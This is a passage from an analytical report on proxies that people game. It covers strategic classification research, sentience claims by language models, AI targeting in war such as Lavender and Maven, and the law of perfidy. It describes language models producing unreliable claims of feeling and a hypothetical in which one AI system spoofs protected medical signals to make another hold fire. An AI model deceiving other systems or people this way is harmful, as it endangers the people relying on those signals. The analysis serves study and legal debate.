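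Most of the statuses in this report have no comparable feature. Shaving, for example, can make someone look younger without changing their age. Combatant status comes a little closer, because firing at soldiers is part of the conduct that makes a civilian liable to attack, so someone who stops firing to avoid being shot has changed more than their appearance. Spam comes closer still. Hardt and colleagues point out that if a spammer's message links to malware, removing the link defeats the purpose of the message. The link is hard to give up because it is close to what makes the message harmful. The spammer will therefore try to disguise it instead, and the filter's effectiveness depends on how well it detects disguised links.

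### Making honest effort cheaper in the long run

People who can improve may still prefer to fake it. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) cites a finding by Jin and colleagues that a deployer can encourage improvement only if some way of improving achieves more for the same effort than every way of gaming. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, found a possible way around this. They replaced the single test with a series of tests, each slightly harder and better rewarded than the last. At each level, the system promotes a person, demotes them, or leaves them in place if its confidence is too low.

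Over a series of tests, improving has an advantage over faking because most of the improvement carries over to the next test, while a faker has to start again. In one set of simulations, a unit of improvement took 0.80 units of effort, a unit of faking took 0.75, and people lost a tenth of their real skill between tests. Suppose someone starts with no skill and needs to show 10 units of it at every test. Improving takes 8 units of effort for the first test, but only 0.80 for each later test, to replace the skill that has faded. Faking takes 7.50 every time. By the second test, improving has taken less effort in total, even though it takes more per unit.

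In the simulations, people who never faked reached higher levels and did better overall than people who never improved, and their lead grew as the designers divided the same climb into more steps. The mathematical guarantee fails if faking takes far less effort than improving or if the rewards are very large. It also compares only people who commit to never faking or never improving. Someone who thinks only about the next test will always fake, since that takes less effort in the short run. Huang and colleagues have no theorem about people who plan ahead and can do both, but in a further simulation the best plan they found involved more improvement than faking. Ladders suit a status that people can earn, such as that of a trusted seller, but not one that depends on age, which effort can't change.

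### Hiding the rule or choosing it at random

Deployers often respond to gaming by keeping their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the verdicts. Secrecy can also increase the deployer's own errors. In the exam where tricks cost everyone 0.1 a point, imagine that the examiner raises the pass mark to 70 while candidates still believe it is 60. Candidates with honest scores in the fifties buy enough points to reach 60, and fail. Those in the sixties buy nothing and also fail, although they deserve to pass and would have bought the extra points if they had known the real mark. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) calls the extra error caused by secrecy the "price of opacity". It gives a condition under which secrecy does add error, in which case even a deployer that cares only about accuracy should publish its rule.

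People who can't see the current rule may rely on past ones, as university applicants do when they look up last year's cutoff scores. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a deployer that updates its rule while people respond to a weighted average of its past rules. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the deployer's mistakes by a factor that grows with the length of people's memories. If each rule carries 0.9 times the weight of the one after it, the factor is on the order of ten. The result applies to deployers that don't randomise, in settings where some rule would make no mistakes. Because it describes the worst case, it shows that secrecy can greatly increase mistakes, but not that it usually does.

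A deployer can instead announce several possible rules without revealing which one it will use. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes a firm that tells applicants its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but not which. Strong applicants are ready for both, while those who are good at only one must prepare for the other or give up. In a synthetic test, after people had adapted, an ordinary classifier was 62.9 percent accurate, and one that accounted for gaming under a published rule was 88.4 percent accurate. Announcing three possible rules and using one of them raised accuracy to 99.2 percent.

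Hikri and Rosenfeld built that data to show what ambiguity can do, so the size of the gain means little for other data. They also proved that hiding only the pass mark, while publishing how the score works, can't raise the best accuracy a deployer could achieve. Their most questionable assumption is that people adapt only if they are sure to pass under every announced rule. That may be true of a job applicant who faces weeks of preparation, but a teenager who can try again for free has no reason to be so cautious.

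Choosing the rule at random is a related method. It didn't help the drone in the earlier example because the men on the track weren't responding to the software. Suppose that two tests are equally good, that faking either costs 0.6, and that passing is worth 1. If everyone knows which test will be used, faking it gains 0.4. If the deployer tosses a coin to choose the test after people have prepared, faking one costs 0.6 for an even chance of passing, worth only 0.5, and faking both costs 1.2 for a pass worth 1. Neither is worthwhile, and honest people pass whichever test is chosen.

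Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, proved that the best random choice of rule is never less accurate than the best fixed rule. This is because a deployer can always give one rule a probability of 100 percent. They also proved that the random choice is strictly better when the best fixed rule still makes errors and two equally good rules call for entirely different responses. In my two-test example, this benefit can disappear if faking each test costs 0.4 instead of 0.6, because faking both then costs 0.8 and guarantees a pass worth 1. Free retries have a similar effect, because someone who has faked one test can keep applying until it comes up.

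Randomising looks less favourable when the deployer has to learn its rule over time. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, considered a deployer that learns from a long series of people, in an order chosen to cause as many mistakes as possible. When an error-free rule exists, randomising can reduce mistakes over a short series, but over a long enough one it can't beat the limit that already applied to deployers that don't randomise. They also cite a result by Ahmadi and colleagues that favours drawing a rule at random and announcing it before people respond. If the deployer keeps the draw secret, its excess mistakes can keep growing in proportion to the number of people it judges. A deployer therefore can't assume that an unpredictable rule is safer. These results are consistent with Geary and Gouk, who compare the best rules for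 a fixed population and leave out learning against an adversary.

Cofone and Strandburg, who are law professors, are suspicious of secrecy for a different reason. A deployer that says it must prevent gaming may really want to hide a biased or badly made system. They argue that disclosure seriously increases gaming only if four conditions hold:

- The proxy is loose enough to leave room for gaming.
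- The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
- Changing those features is worth the cost.
- The change improves the verdict without making the person more eligible.

A deployer can therefore publish its error rates or describe its training data without much risk, because applicants cannot alter either. Cofone and Strandburg list age among the traits that are too costly or impossible to change. Age itself is, but most age checks rely on a face or a typed-in date, which people can change easily. A platform might have a reasonable case for refusing to reveal the exact threshold of its face scan, but a much weaker case for refusing to reveal how many 15-year-olds get through.

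### When nobody is trying to cheat

A proxy can also fail in much the same way without an adversary. The philosopher Jonathan Birch discusses such a case, the "gaming problem", in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). Sentience is the capacity to have feelings such as pain and pleasure, and many philosophers think it gives a being a moral claim on others. Since nobody can observe another creature's feelings, scientists rely on behaviour. For instance, hermit crabs given small electric shocks abandon a poor shell more readily than a good one, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the value of the shell and don't merely flinch.

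Language models can produce far more impressive signs of feeling than crabs can. They can describe pain, plead for their lives and explain what they would give up to avoid suffering. But unlike crabs, they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people do all of these things. A model that feels nothing could therefore produce the same sentences, because its developers trained it to predict what a person would write. Birch argues that such behaviour loses most of its value as evidence when the training data is full of it.

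This isn't gaming as defined here, because the model need not be responding to anyone's test of sentience or trying to persuade anyone. But the condition about how hard a sign is to produce still explains the failure. A sign is informative if things that lack the status seldom display it. They will display it often if it is easy to produce, whether or not they mean to deceive, and a trained language model can produce a sentence about pain as easily as one about the weather.

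A proxy that has no adversary now may also gain one later. A company that sells AI companions could profit from a model that seems to have feelings, while another company might train its model to deny having any to avoid awkward questions. Both would be adapting to how people judge sentience, and a model's denial of feelings would then be no better evidence than a claim to have them.

One response is to remove the source of the imitation. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed testing whether an AI system develops ideas about consciousness without access to what humans have said about it. Filtering every trace of human feeling out of a training set would be hard, and a model trained without any might lack the words to describe its own feelings. Birch would instead look for signs of sentience in how a system processes information, because one can't acquire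 those signs simply by copying what people write. That requires a theory of which kinds of processing matter for sentience, and scientists don't agree on one.

The gaming problem doesn't show that language models lack feelings. A model in pain and a model that feels none might describe pain in the same words, so a reader couldn't tell them apart from a transcript alone.

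## Recognising combatants by sight, signals and behaviour

The law of armed conflict has several tests for deciding whom soldiers may attack, and camera footage or an intercepted phone call provides only indirect evidence for most of them.

### The legal tests

Members of a state's regular armed forces are the easiest case. National law determines who belongs, and members normally wear uniforms and serve in permanent units. With few exceptions, the enemy may attack them whatever their job, so an army cook is a lawful target until he leaves active duty or becomes hors de combat.

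Insurgents keep no official register and often wear no uniform. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance on who counts as a member of an insurgent group. Members are those with a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in the fighting, including preparing or commanding attacks. Someone the group has recruited, trained and equipped to fight can meet this test before their first attack. The group's financiers and propagandists don't meet it, and neither do people who smuggle or repair its weapons outside particular operations. The ICRC rejected tests based on family ties or abstract affiliation because they invite error and abuse.

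Everyone else is a civilian, and an army may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) sets out the ICRC's three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause the harm directly, either in one step or as an integral part of a coordinated operation that does so. It must also be designed to support one side against the other. A lookout at an ambush meets these conditions even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. A person who plants a roadside bomb also meets them, but a person who only assembles its parts does not.

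The ICRC counts the journey to and from such an act as part of the act. An army may therefore attack a farmer as he walks home from planting a bomb, but it may not attack him at breakfast the next day unless he has a continuous combat function. Drone footage of him at breakfast would look the same whether or not he had that function.

Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, protects people who are hors de combat. The philosopher Nathan Wood stresses in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that it covers anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so an attacker can't excuse himself by saying he failed to notice an obvious surrender. Surrender is unusual because the person's own signal largely creates the protected status. A sensor that recognises raised hands and a dropped rifle has therefore detected most of what gives the person that status. Wounds are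 harder to judge, since a soldier lying still may be unconscious or taking cover.

Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough. The United States never ratified the protocol, and the Defense Department's 2015 *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law contains no such presumption. Leading experts called this a "clear error", according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The department changed the passage in July 2023, and the manual now requires attackers to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

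Governments also disagree with the ICRC about membership. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's guidance with the American manual, which lets commanders infer membership from circumstantial evidence, such as a person's use of a group's safe houses or secret routes. Two armies could therefore classify a man on such a route differently even if both interpreted the same video of him correctly.

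### The features armies use

None of these tests mentions a person's sex, age or phone contacts, but armies have used all three.

| Legal test | Ground | Features used in practice | Who else may show them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of regular forces | Formal membership | Uniform, insignia, military vehicle | An army medic |
| Continuous combat function | Lasting role in the fighting | Phone contacts, places visited, sex and age | A fighter's brother, a financier |
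| Direct participation | A particular act, while it lasts | Weapon in hand, digging beside a road | An armed farmer, a road worker |
| Hors de combat | Surrender, capture or incapacity | Raised hands, white flag, lying still | A soldier taking cover |

Uniforms are the most reliable of these features because armies issue them partly so that others can tell soldiers from civilians. Protocol I obliges fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. If they can't, they must at least carry their weapons openly. A weapon is weaker evidence than a uniform because, as Wood notes, civilians in civil wars and failed states may need to carry the same guns as the fighters.

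Sex and age are even weaker signs that someone is a combatant. Most fighters are men between about 15 and 50, but so are a large share of civilians in most places.

### Why most of the people flagged may be civilians

In an invented example, an army monitors 100,000 men, of whom 1 percent are fighters, using software that flags 90 percent of fighters and 5 percent of civilians. The software flags 900 of the 1,000 fighters and 4,950 of the 99,000 civilians. Only about 15 percent of the 5,850 flagged men are fighters, so it would be a mistake to read the 90 percent detection rate as the share of flagged men who are fighters. For that share to reach 90 percent, the software could flag only 100 civilians, or about one in a thousand.

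If the fighters learn which features matter and change them, the software may flag only 45 percent of the fighters. Civilians have no reason to change anything, so it still flags 4,950 of them, and the share of fighters among the flagged men falls to 8 percent. The army might then lower the threshold. If that brings the number of fighters flagged back to 900 but raises the proportion of civilians flagged to 15 percent, only 6 percent of the flagged men will be fighters.

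| Situation | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% are fighters | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Fighters adapt | 450 | 4,950 | 8% |
| Army lowers the threshold | 900 | 14,850 | 6% |
| 20% are fighters, no adaptation | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |

The last row is for the original software in a place where fighters are common, such as a town near the front line. An army that tests its software there and then uses it across a whole country will get far worse results than it expects.

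Fighters adapt to the ways they are identified. In 2014 a former American drone operator told The Intercept, a news site, that Taliban leaders who knew the United States was tracking their phones would mix up their SIM cards in a bag at meetings and each leave with a different one. This helps conceal the leaders but also endangers other people, because an army that uses a phone as a proxy for its owner may kill whoever is carrying it. The operator said that some targets lent their phones to relatives.

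### Signature strikes

From 2008 the CIA carried out "signature strikes" in Pakistan, attacking unidentified people whose behaviour it associated with militants. One official told The New York Times of a joke that the CIA would mistake three men doing jumping jacks for a terrorist training camp. The newspaper reported in May 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death.

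The government later denied counting the dead in this way. In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence stated that military-age men near a target were not automatically combatants. The accompanying figures estimated that 473 strikes of all kinds outside the main war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. The government acknowledged that outside organisations' estimates ranged from 200 to more than 900. Different ideas of who counts as a combatant could explain some of that gap, but the government did not publish the evidence about individual deaths needed to check this.

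The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller reviewed the reported signatures in a 2013 article and concluded that some were legally adequate. Handling explosives, for example, is close to direct participation in hostilities. But he rejected others, such as being a military-age man in an area of known terrorist activity or associating with known militants, because a shopkeeper could fit both.

If an army uses age and sex to choose its targets and then to classify the dead, its mistakes will not appear in its records. In the first row of the table, an army that killed all 5,850 flagged men would report 5,850 dead fighters and no civilians. Something like this may have happened in Somalia, where the United States has fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab. The Intercept (2019) described a military finding that relied on unexplained "circumstantial factors" and classed one of the dead as a terrorist,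 although he was apparently not even "associated" with the group.

### Lavender and scores for individuals

An army can also combine many weak features into a score for each person. Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm, illustrates this in its interactive feature *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional example based on technology that militaries use. A system rates a town's residents from 1 to 10 and classifies anyone who scores seven or more as a member of the opposing army. A 30-year-old named Christo scores seven. He has made six calls to members of that army in two weeks, many of his online contacts belong to it, and cameras have tracked him near one of its bases three times. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and skips some of it. A civilian whose brother was stationed at the base might have a similar record.

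The best-known real case is Lavender, an Israeli system that the journalist Yuval Abraham described in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Abraham also cited a book in which the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit suggested features for such a system, including being in a chat group with a known militant and frequently changing phone or address.

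According to the officers, a manual check of a sample had found the list about 90 percent accurate, and the army then approved its wide use. That is far better than the 15 percent in the invented example, partly because fighters made up more than 1 percent of the men in Gaza. But if the figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake. The officers said the system sometimes picked out police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because they communicated in similar ways to militants.

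The sample may also have become a poor guide as the war went on. Most people in Gaza had to leave their homes, often repeatedly, and many changed or shared phones. These behaviours would then have been weak evidence that someone was a fighter, even if no fighter had adapted to Lavender.

The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That check would catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother. To remove more errors, a reviewer has to consult evidence that the score doesn't already reflect, which usually takes longer than 20 seconds.

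The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its analysts had to verify each target independently. Both accounts acknowledge that such a tool existed but differ on whether officers treated its output as a lead or as a decision. Outsiders would need records of individual strikes to find out.

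### Project Maven in Syria and Somalia

Project Maven is an American military programme that uses software to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage and other images. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, describes the programme's role in the October 2019 raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most American surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat.

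Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was to infer from the vehicle's presence near the compound that the people inside were fighters. Better image recognition would not have prevented that mistake, and it might even have made the attack more likely, because the commander could not have attacked a vehicle that nobody had noticed.

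Maven also reached Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the Airwars figures for the two years before and after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

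If each strike had continued to kill 0.39 civilians on average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. More frequent strikes therefore account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. This calculation doesn't identify a cause, but AI may have contributed to the increase in strikes, because one of Maven's purposes was to help the military find more targets faster.

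Looser rules for strikes are a strong rival explanation. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The looser rules applied for at most nine of the 24 months before Maven arrived, but presumably for all 24 afterwards. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each, even without the new software.

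Part of the change in the counts could reflect different recording methods. According to Airwars' page *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The same page estimated 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007. The minimums for the four years around Maven's arrival alone add up to 104, which exceeds the lower estimate for the whole period, so the two sets of figures probably reflect different standards for including a death.

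The comparison shows that civilian harm rose after Maven arrived, which counts against the claim that the software made strikes in Somalia safer. But it can't show that Maven caused the rise. Shabibi found no evidence that the technology reduced harm, but acknowledged that conclusions about its role are nearly impossible because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. With a list of those strikes, researchers could compare them with others carried out in the same months and under the same rules, though even that could mislead if commanders used Maven mainly for the harder cases.

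Palantir, which supplies Maven's main software platform, replied that its technology is "critical" to protecting civilians. The statement quoted by Bot Mutiny gives no figures. Early versions were unreliable. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reports detection accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10 percent, though these figures are not specific to Somalia.

Answers may become harder to get. In *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) reported that the Pentagon had cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database, while developing an AI assistant to speed up the work.

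### Whether machines must be able to tell fighters from civilians

The roboticist Noel Sharkey has long argued that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input, can't satisfy the principle of distinction. Trabucco and Heller set out his three reasons in *Beyond the Ban*. Sensors may reveal that something is a human but not much else, the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and machines lack the common sense and awareness needed on a battlefield.

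The first reason is weaker now that software can recognise clothing, weapons and gestures. The second matters less for software that learns from labelled examples, but someone has to label them, and an army rarely learns for certain which of the people it watched or killed were fighters. Software trained on an intelligence agency's past judgements will reproduce them, including the mistakes.

Wood's main reply to Sharkey and other critics is that the principle of distinction applies to attacks, which people carry out, and not to weapons. Nobody expects a bomb to distinguish soldiers from civilians. In his example, an enemy command centre in a city contains mostly soldiers and five to ten civilians. An army could destroy the building with a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone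 for a pistol. The army expects the drone to kill three to five of the civilians. Wood argues that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone would be too, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm may even require the army to use it.

An obvious objection is that the drone picks out the cleaner and shoots her, whereas the bomb kills her incidentally. Wood answers that a machine is not an agent and can't attack anyone in the legal sense. The attacker is the commander, who targets the same building with either weapon.

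This is persuasive for the command centre, where the army already has a lawful target and the drone only limits the damage. It is much less persuasive when an army sends a drone after one man because of his phone contacts. That man is the target, so if he is a civilian, his death is not incidental to an attack on a larger military objective. Whether killing him was still an honest mistake depends on how good the army's evidence was, and therefore on the quality of the proxy.

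Wood's account is stricter here than his conclusion suggests. He accepts that neither humans nor machines can usually tell fighters from civilians when nobody wears a uniform and no fighting is taking place. The law will then often require soldiers to hold their fire until someone acts violently. A machine could apply that rule by checking whether a person is pointing a weapon at somebody. It would miss a lookout or a man directing mortar fire by phone, both of whom may be lawful targets, but it would kill few civilians. The rule would also have prohibited many signature strikes, since men in a moving truck are seldom fighting. Armies that want to attack people who aren't acting violently have to prove their membership of an armed group, which means relying again on phone records and travel routes.

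Trabucco and Heller think both sides have neglected how badly soldiers perform. They cite research attributing nearly half of the civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan to human misidentification. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost, even though armies have every reason to recognise their own equipment. Experiments have also found that people holding a gun are more likely to see a gun in someone else's hand.

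In one case from Afghanistan, American soldiers came across a group of women and girls cutting grass with sickles. Previous attacks in the area had led the soldiers to expect hostility. They mistook the sickles for guns and assumed the group were men because none wore a headscarf. The women were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all aged between six and 17.

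Software with a good camera and no fear of dying might well have recognised the sickles. But it could not have helped Barakat, because nobody had mistaken the vehicle for something else. Machines have their clearest advantage when a soldier would misperceive an object. The advantage is much smaller when everyone perceives the object correctly but is unsure who is using it and why. Trabucco and Heller concede that machine judgement lagged behind machine observation, and they want researchers to compare soldiers and machines on each task that a decision requires, since the results may differ by task.

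Any such comparison should include opponents who adapt. Some people worry that insurgents could trick robots by hiding their weapons. Trabucco and Heller quote a standard reply, that weaker forces have posed as civilians to fool human soldiers for centuries. That is true, but soldiers vary in what they notice, whereas a thousand copies of the same software will all fall for the same trick, and will all misjudge a civilian who happens to show the features they associate with combatants. Average error rates don't show whether mistakes are shared in this way.

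### The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva conference

The ICRC proposes barring autonomous weapons from selecting people as targets. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), submitted in August, contains two additions to the draft text of the group, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

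One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile (the set of features that causes the weapon to strike) represents people in some other way. A drone that searches for a uniform, a face or a person carrying a rifle would be illegal however accurate it was.

One proposal would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. The law also lets armies attack ordinary objects that have become military through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to normal service. The bus looks the same throughout, so a weapon that recognised it could easily strike after it had regained its protection. A tank's shape and military status both come from its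 design, so a proxy based on shape is much less likely to fail. Wood notes, however, that some anti-tank weapons can mistake heavy construction or farm vehicles for armour.

The ICRC argues for excluding people entirely as targets because it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects that police forces would want these weapons, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

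Wood's command centre is the most serious counterexample. The proposal would prohibit a drone that kills three to five civilians but not an otherwise lawful bomb that kills all the civilians there. The ICRC could reply that few real targets are as clear-cut as this one, and that an army with such drones would not use them only against command centres. This reply depends on a prediction that could be wrong. Trabucco and Heller wrote before the proposal, in response to an earlier ICRC call to rule out such weapons. They object that a ban would lead to more deaths if machines became better than soldiers at distinguishing combatants from civilians. They also doubt that the states developing these weapons would ever join a ban.

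They do support a fallback similar to part of the ICRC's plan, in which weapons may select targets on their own only from categories that are unquestionably targetable. The disagreement is then mainly about whether a soldier in uniform belongs in one of those categories. He usually does until he is wounded or surrenders, and tests could measure how reliably a particular weapon detects either change.

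The proposal would also not cover most of the systems in this section. The definition in the Geneva talks covers only a system that both selects and strikes a target, so according to Bot Mutiny it excludes Maven. It would presumably exclude Lavender too, since in both cases a human officer ordered the attack. So an army could keep building profiles of people from their phones and movements, as long as somebody approved each strike, even after only 20 seconds of review.

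ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states at a week-long conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to a ban or other binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text, and campaigners accused Russia and the United States of doing so. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" that people could see as a glass half full or half empty.

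## Imitating protected status in war

The Taliban leaders who swapped SIM cards were trying to escape notice, which the law of armed conflict broadly allows. The law is much stricter about imitating someone the enemy has a duty to spare. A soldier may hide under a camouflage net until a patrol comes within range, but he may not pretend to be unconscious, wait for the patrol to lower its rifles, and then open fire.

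### What counts as perfidy

Feigning a wound in order to kill is a form of perfidy. Article 37 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. It defines perfidy as inviting his confidence that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, "with intent to betray that confidence". The International cyber law: interactive toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war* sets out four conditions that an operation must meet:

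1. It concerns a protection that the law of armed conflict itself grants.
2. It invites the adversary to believe that he has this protection or must give it.
3. The deceiver intends to betray that belief.
4. The adversary dies or suffers injury as a result or, on a wider reading, falls into captivity.

A soldier who feigns unconsciousness and then shoots someone meets all four elements of perfidy. A soldier hiding under a camouflage net makes no claim to legal protection, and a patrol passes him only because it hasn't seen him. Protocol I lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of lawful "ruses". A pilot may waste a missile on an inflatable tank, but the decoy gives him no legal reason to hold his fire.

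Article 37 covers only false claims to protection that lead to death, injury or capture. It therefore doesn't cover sending a few soldiers out under a flag of truce only to delay the enemy, an example from Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer. Article 38 still forbids this, because it bans any misuse of the flag of truce or the red cross, whatever the result. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, point out that Article 37 also doesn't cover treachery that only destroys property. The ICRC holds that customary law, which binds even states that haven't joined the treaty, forbids capture by perfidy, but the United States disagrees.

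| Deception | Claims legal protection? | Result | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding under camouflage, then shooting | No | Death | Lawful ruse |
| Feigning wounds, then shooting | Yes | Death | Prohibited perfidy |
| Showing a white flag only to gain time | Yes | Delay | Outside Article 37, but illegal misuse of the flag |
| Posing as civilians to destroy an empty army truck | Yes | Property damage | Outside Article 37 |

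According to Price, the ICRC's draft of Article 37 listed "the disguising of combatants in civilian clothing" as an example of perfidy. Negotiators changed this to feigning civilian status, because a captor could have used the draft wording to punish fighters who should have been treated as prisoners of war. A guerrilla in ordinary clothes who carries his rifle openly when the protocol requires it does not commit perfidy, although a camera system trained to recognize uniforms might well classify him as a civilian.

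A warship may approach under a false flag if it raises its own before opening fire, but it may not pose as a hospital ship or send a false distress signal and then attack. Henderson and colleagues also consider drones built to look like birds and underwater vehicles built to look like fish. An enemy may ignore such a machine because it seems harmless, but the law gives fish no special protection, so the disguise is closer to camouflage. But they would have a human-shaped ground robot wear a uniform, since an unmarked one would endanger real civilians.

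### Why the law protects these signals

A signal can stay reliable when using it deceptively is harder or riskier than using it honestly. A white flag is as easy to raise for an ambush as for a surrender, so the threat of punishment is meant to make the deceptive use riskier.

Suppose that soldiers raise 100 white flags in a year and two are traps. Their opponents may accept that risk. If 20 of the next year's 100 flags are traps, the opponents may start shooting first, and the 80 groups that really wanted to surrender will suffer for it. The law still forbids shooting people who are surrendering, but frightened soldiers may stop obeying it after seeing friends die because they obeyed it.

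Price argues that the ban is meant to let enemies communicate reliably enough to end a war before one side annihilates the other, and to assure soldiers that nobody may lawfully exploit their respect for civilians and other protected people. He contrasts protective signs with passwords, which an army may lawfully steal and use against their owner. The owner can guard a password or change it every day, but a red cross works only if everyone can see it and it always looks the same.

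On this reasoning, the exception for property damage is hard to defend. A false ambulance used to destroy an empty truck casts as much suspicion on the next ambulance as one used to kill a driver. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues more generally that the current law fails to prevent the erosion it is meant to prevent.

Attackers in recent wars have imitated protected people and vehicles to get close to their targets. *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts* describes a suicide bomber who used an ambulance to enter an Afghan police checkpoint in April 2011 and killed six people. In Taji, Iraq, that July, a bomber disguised as a civilian blew up a truck near a municipal building, and a second bomber attacked from among the neighbours who ran to help. Attacks like the one in Afghanistan give police a reason to stop other ambulances, including those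 carrying patients.

Two other real cases, both from 2008, are less clear. The Colombian government freed hostages from the FARC, a guerrilla group, by posing as a humanitarian organisation and using a white helicopter. The operation also captured two guerrillas, and capture is the only result on which the American and ICRC positions differ. Almost all other governments accepted the operation. In Damascus, a bomb hidden in what looked like a civilian vehicle reportedly killed Imad Mughniyah, a leader of the Lebanese group Hezbollah. Lawyers still disagree about whether a parked car invites confidence in a legal protection or merely escapes attention.

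Some famous accusations have no evidence behind them. Henderson and colleagues report that an official inquiry in 2009 found nothing to support Australians' decades-old suspicion that the German raider *Kormoran* had lured the warship *Sydney* close in 1941 with a false surrender, a feigned emergency or some similar trick.

### The false medical convoy

In all these cases, the one allegedly deceived was a person. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by the legal scholars Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, begins with a hypothetical case in which one machine deceives another.

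White, Kwik and Velenczei describe a scenario that they consider plausible, though they cite no real attack of this kind. A surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested road. It classifies the vehicles as medical because they transmit recognised humanitarian codes, move like an evacuation and have digital signatures that match a register of protected vehicles, so it recommends against attacking them. A second system, which controls the weapons, relies on this classification and does not fire. Minutes later, the uncrewed vehicles release armed drones that kill or injure the unprepared defenders.

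The definition of "AI-to-AI perfidy" is narrow. One system must simulate a protected signal, aim it at the way an enemy system recognises protection, cause that system to hold back, and exploit the restraint to harm people. The intent must be that of the humans who designed or directed the deceiving system. If a system learned the deception by itself and nobody foresaw it, the definition would not cover the case. A government could therefore claim that this had happened, and disproving the claim would probably require access to the system and its design records. The definition would also exclude a convoy that used such a signal but destroyed only unmanned vehicles, because no one would have been harmed.

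### Whether a machine can be led to believe

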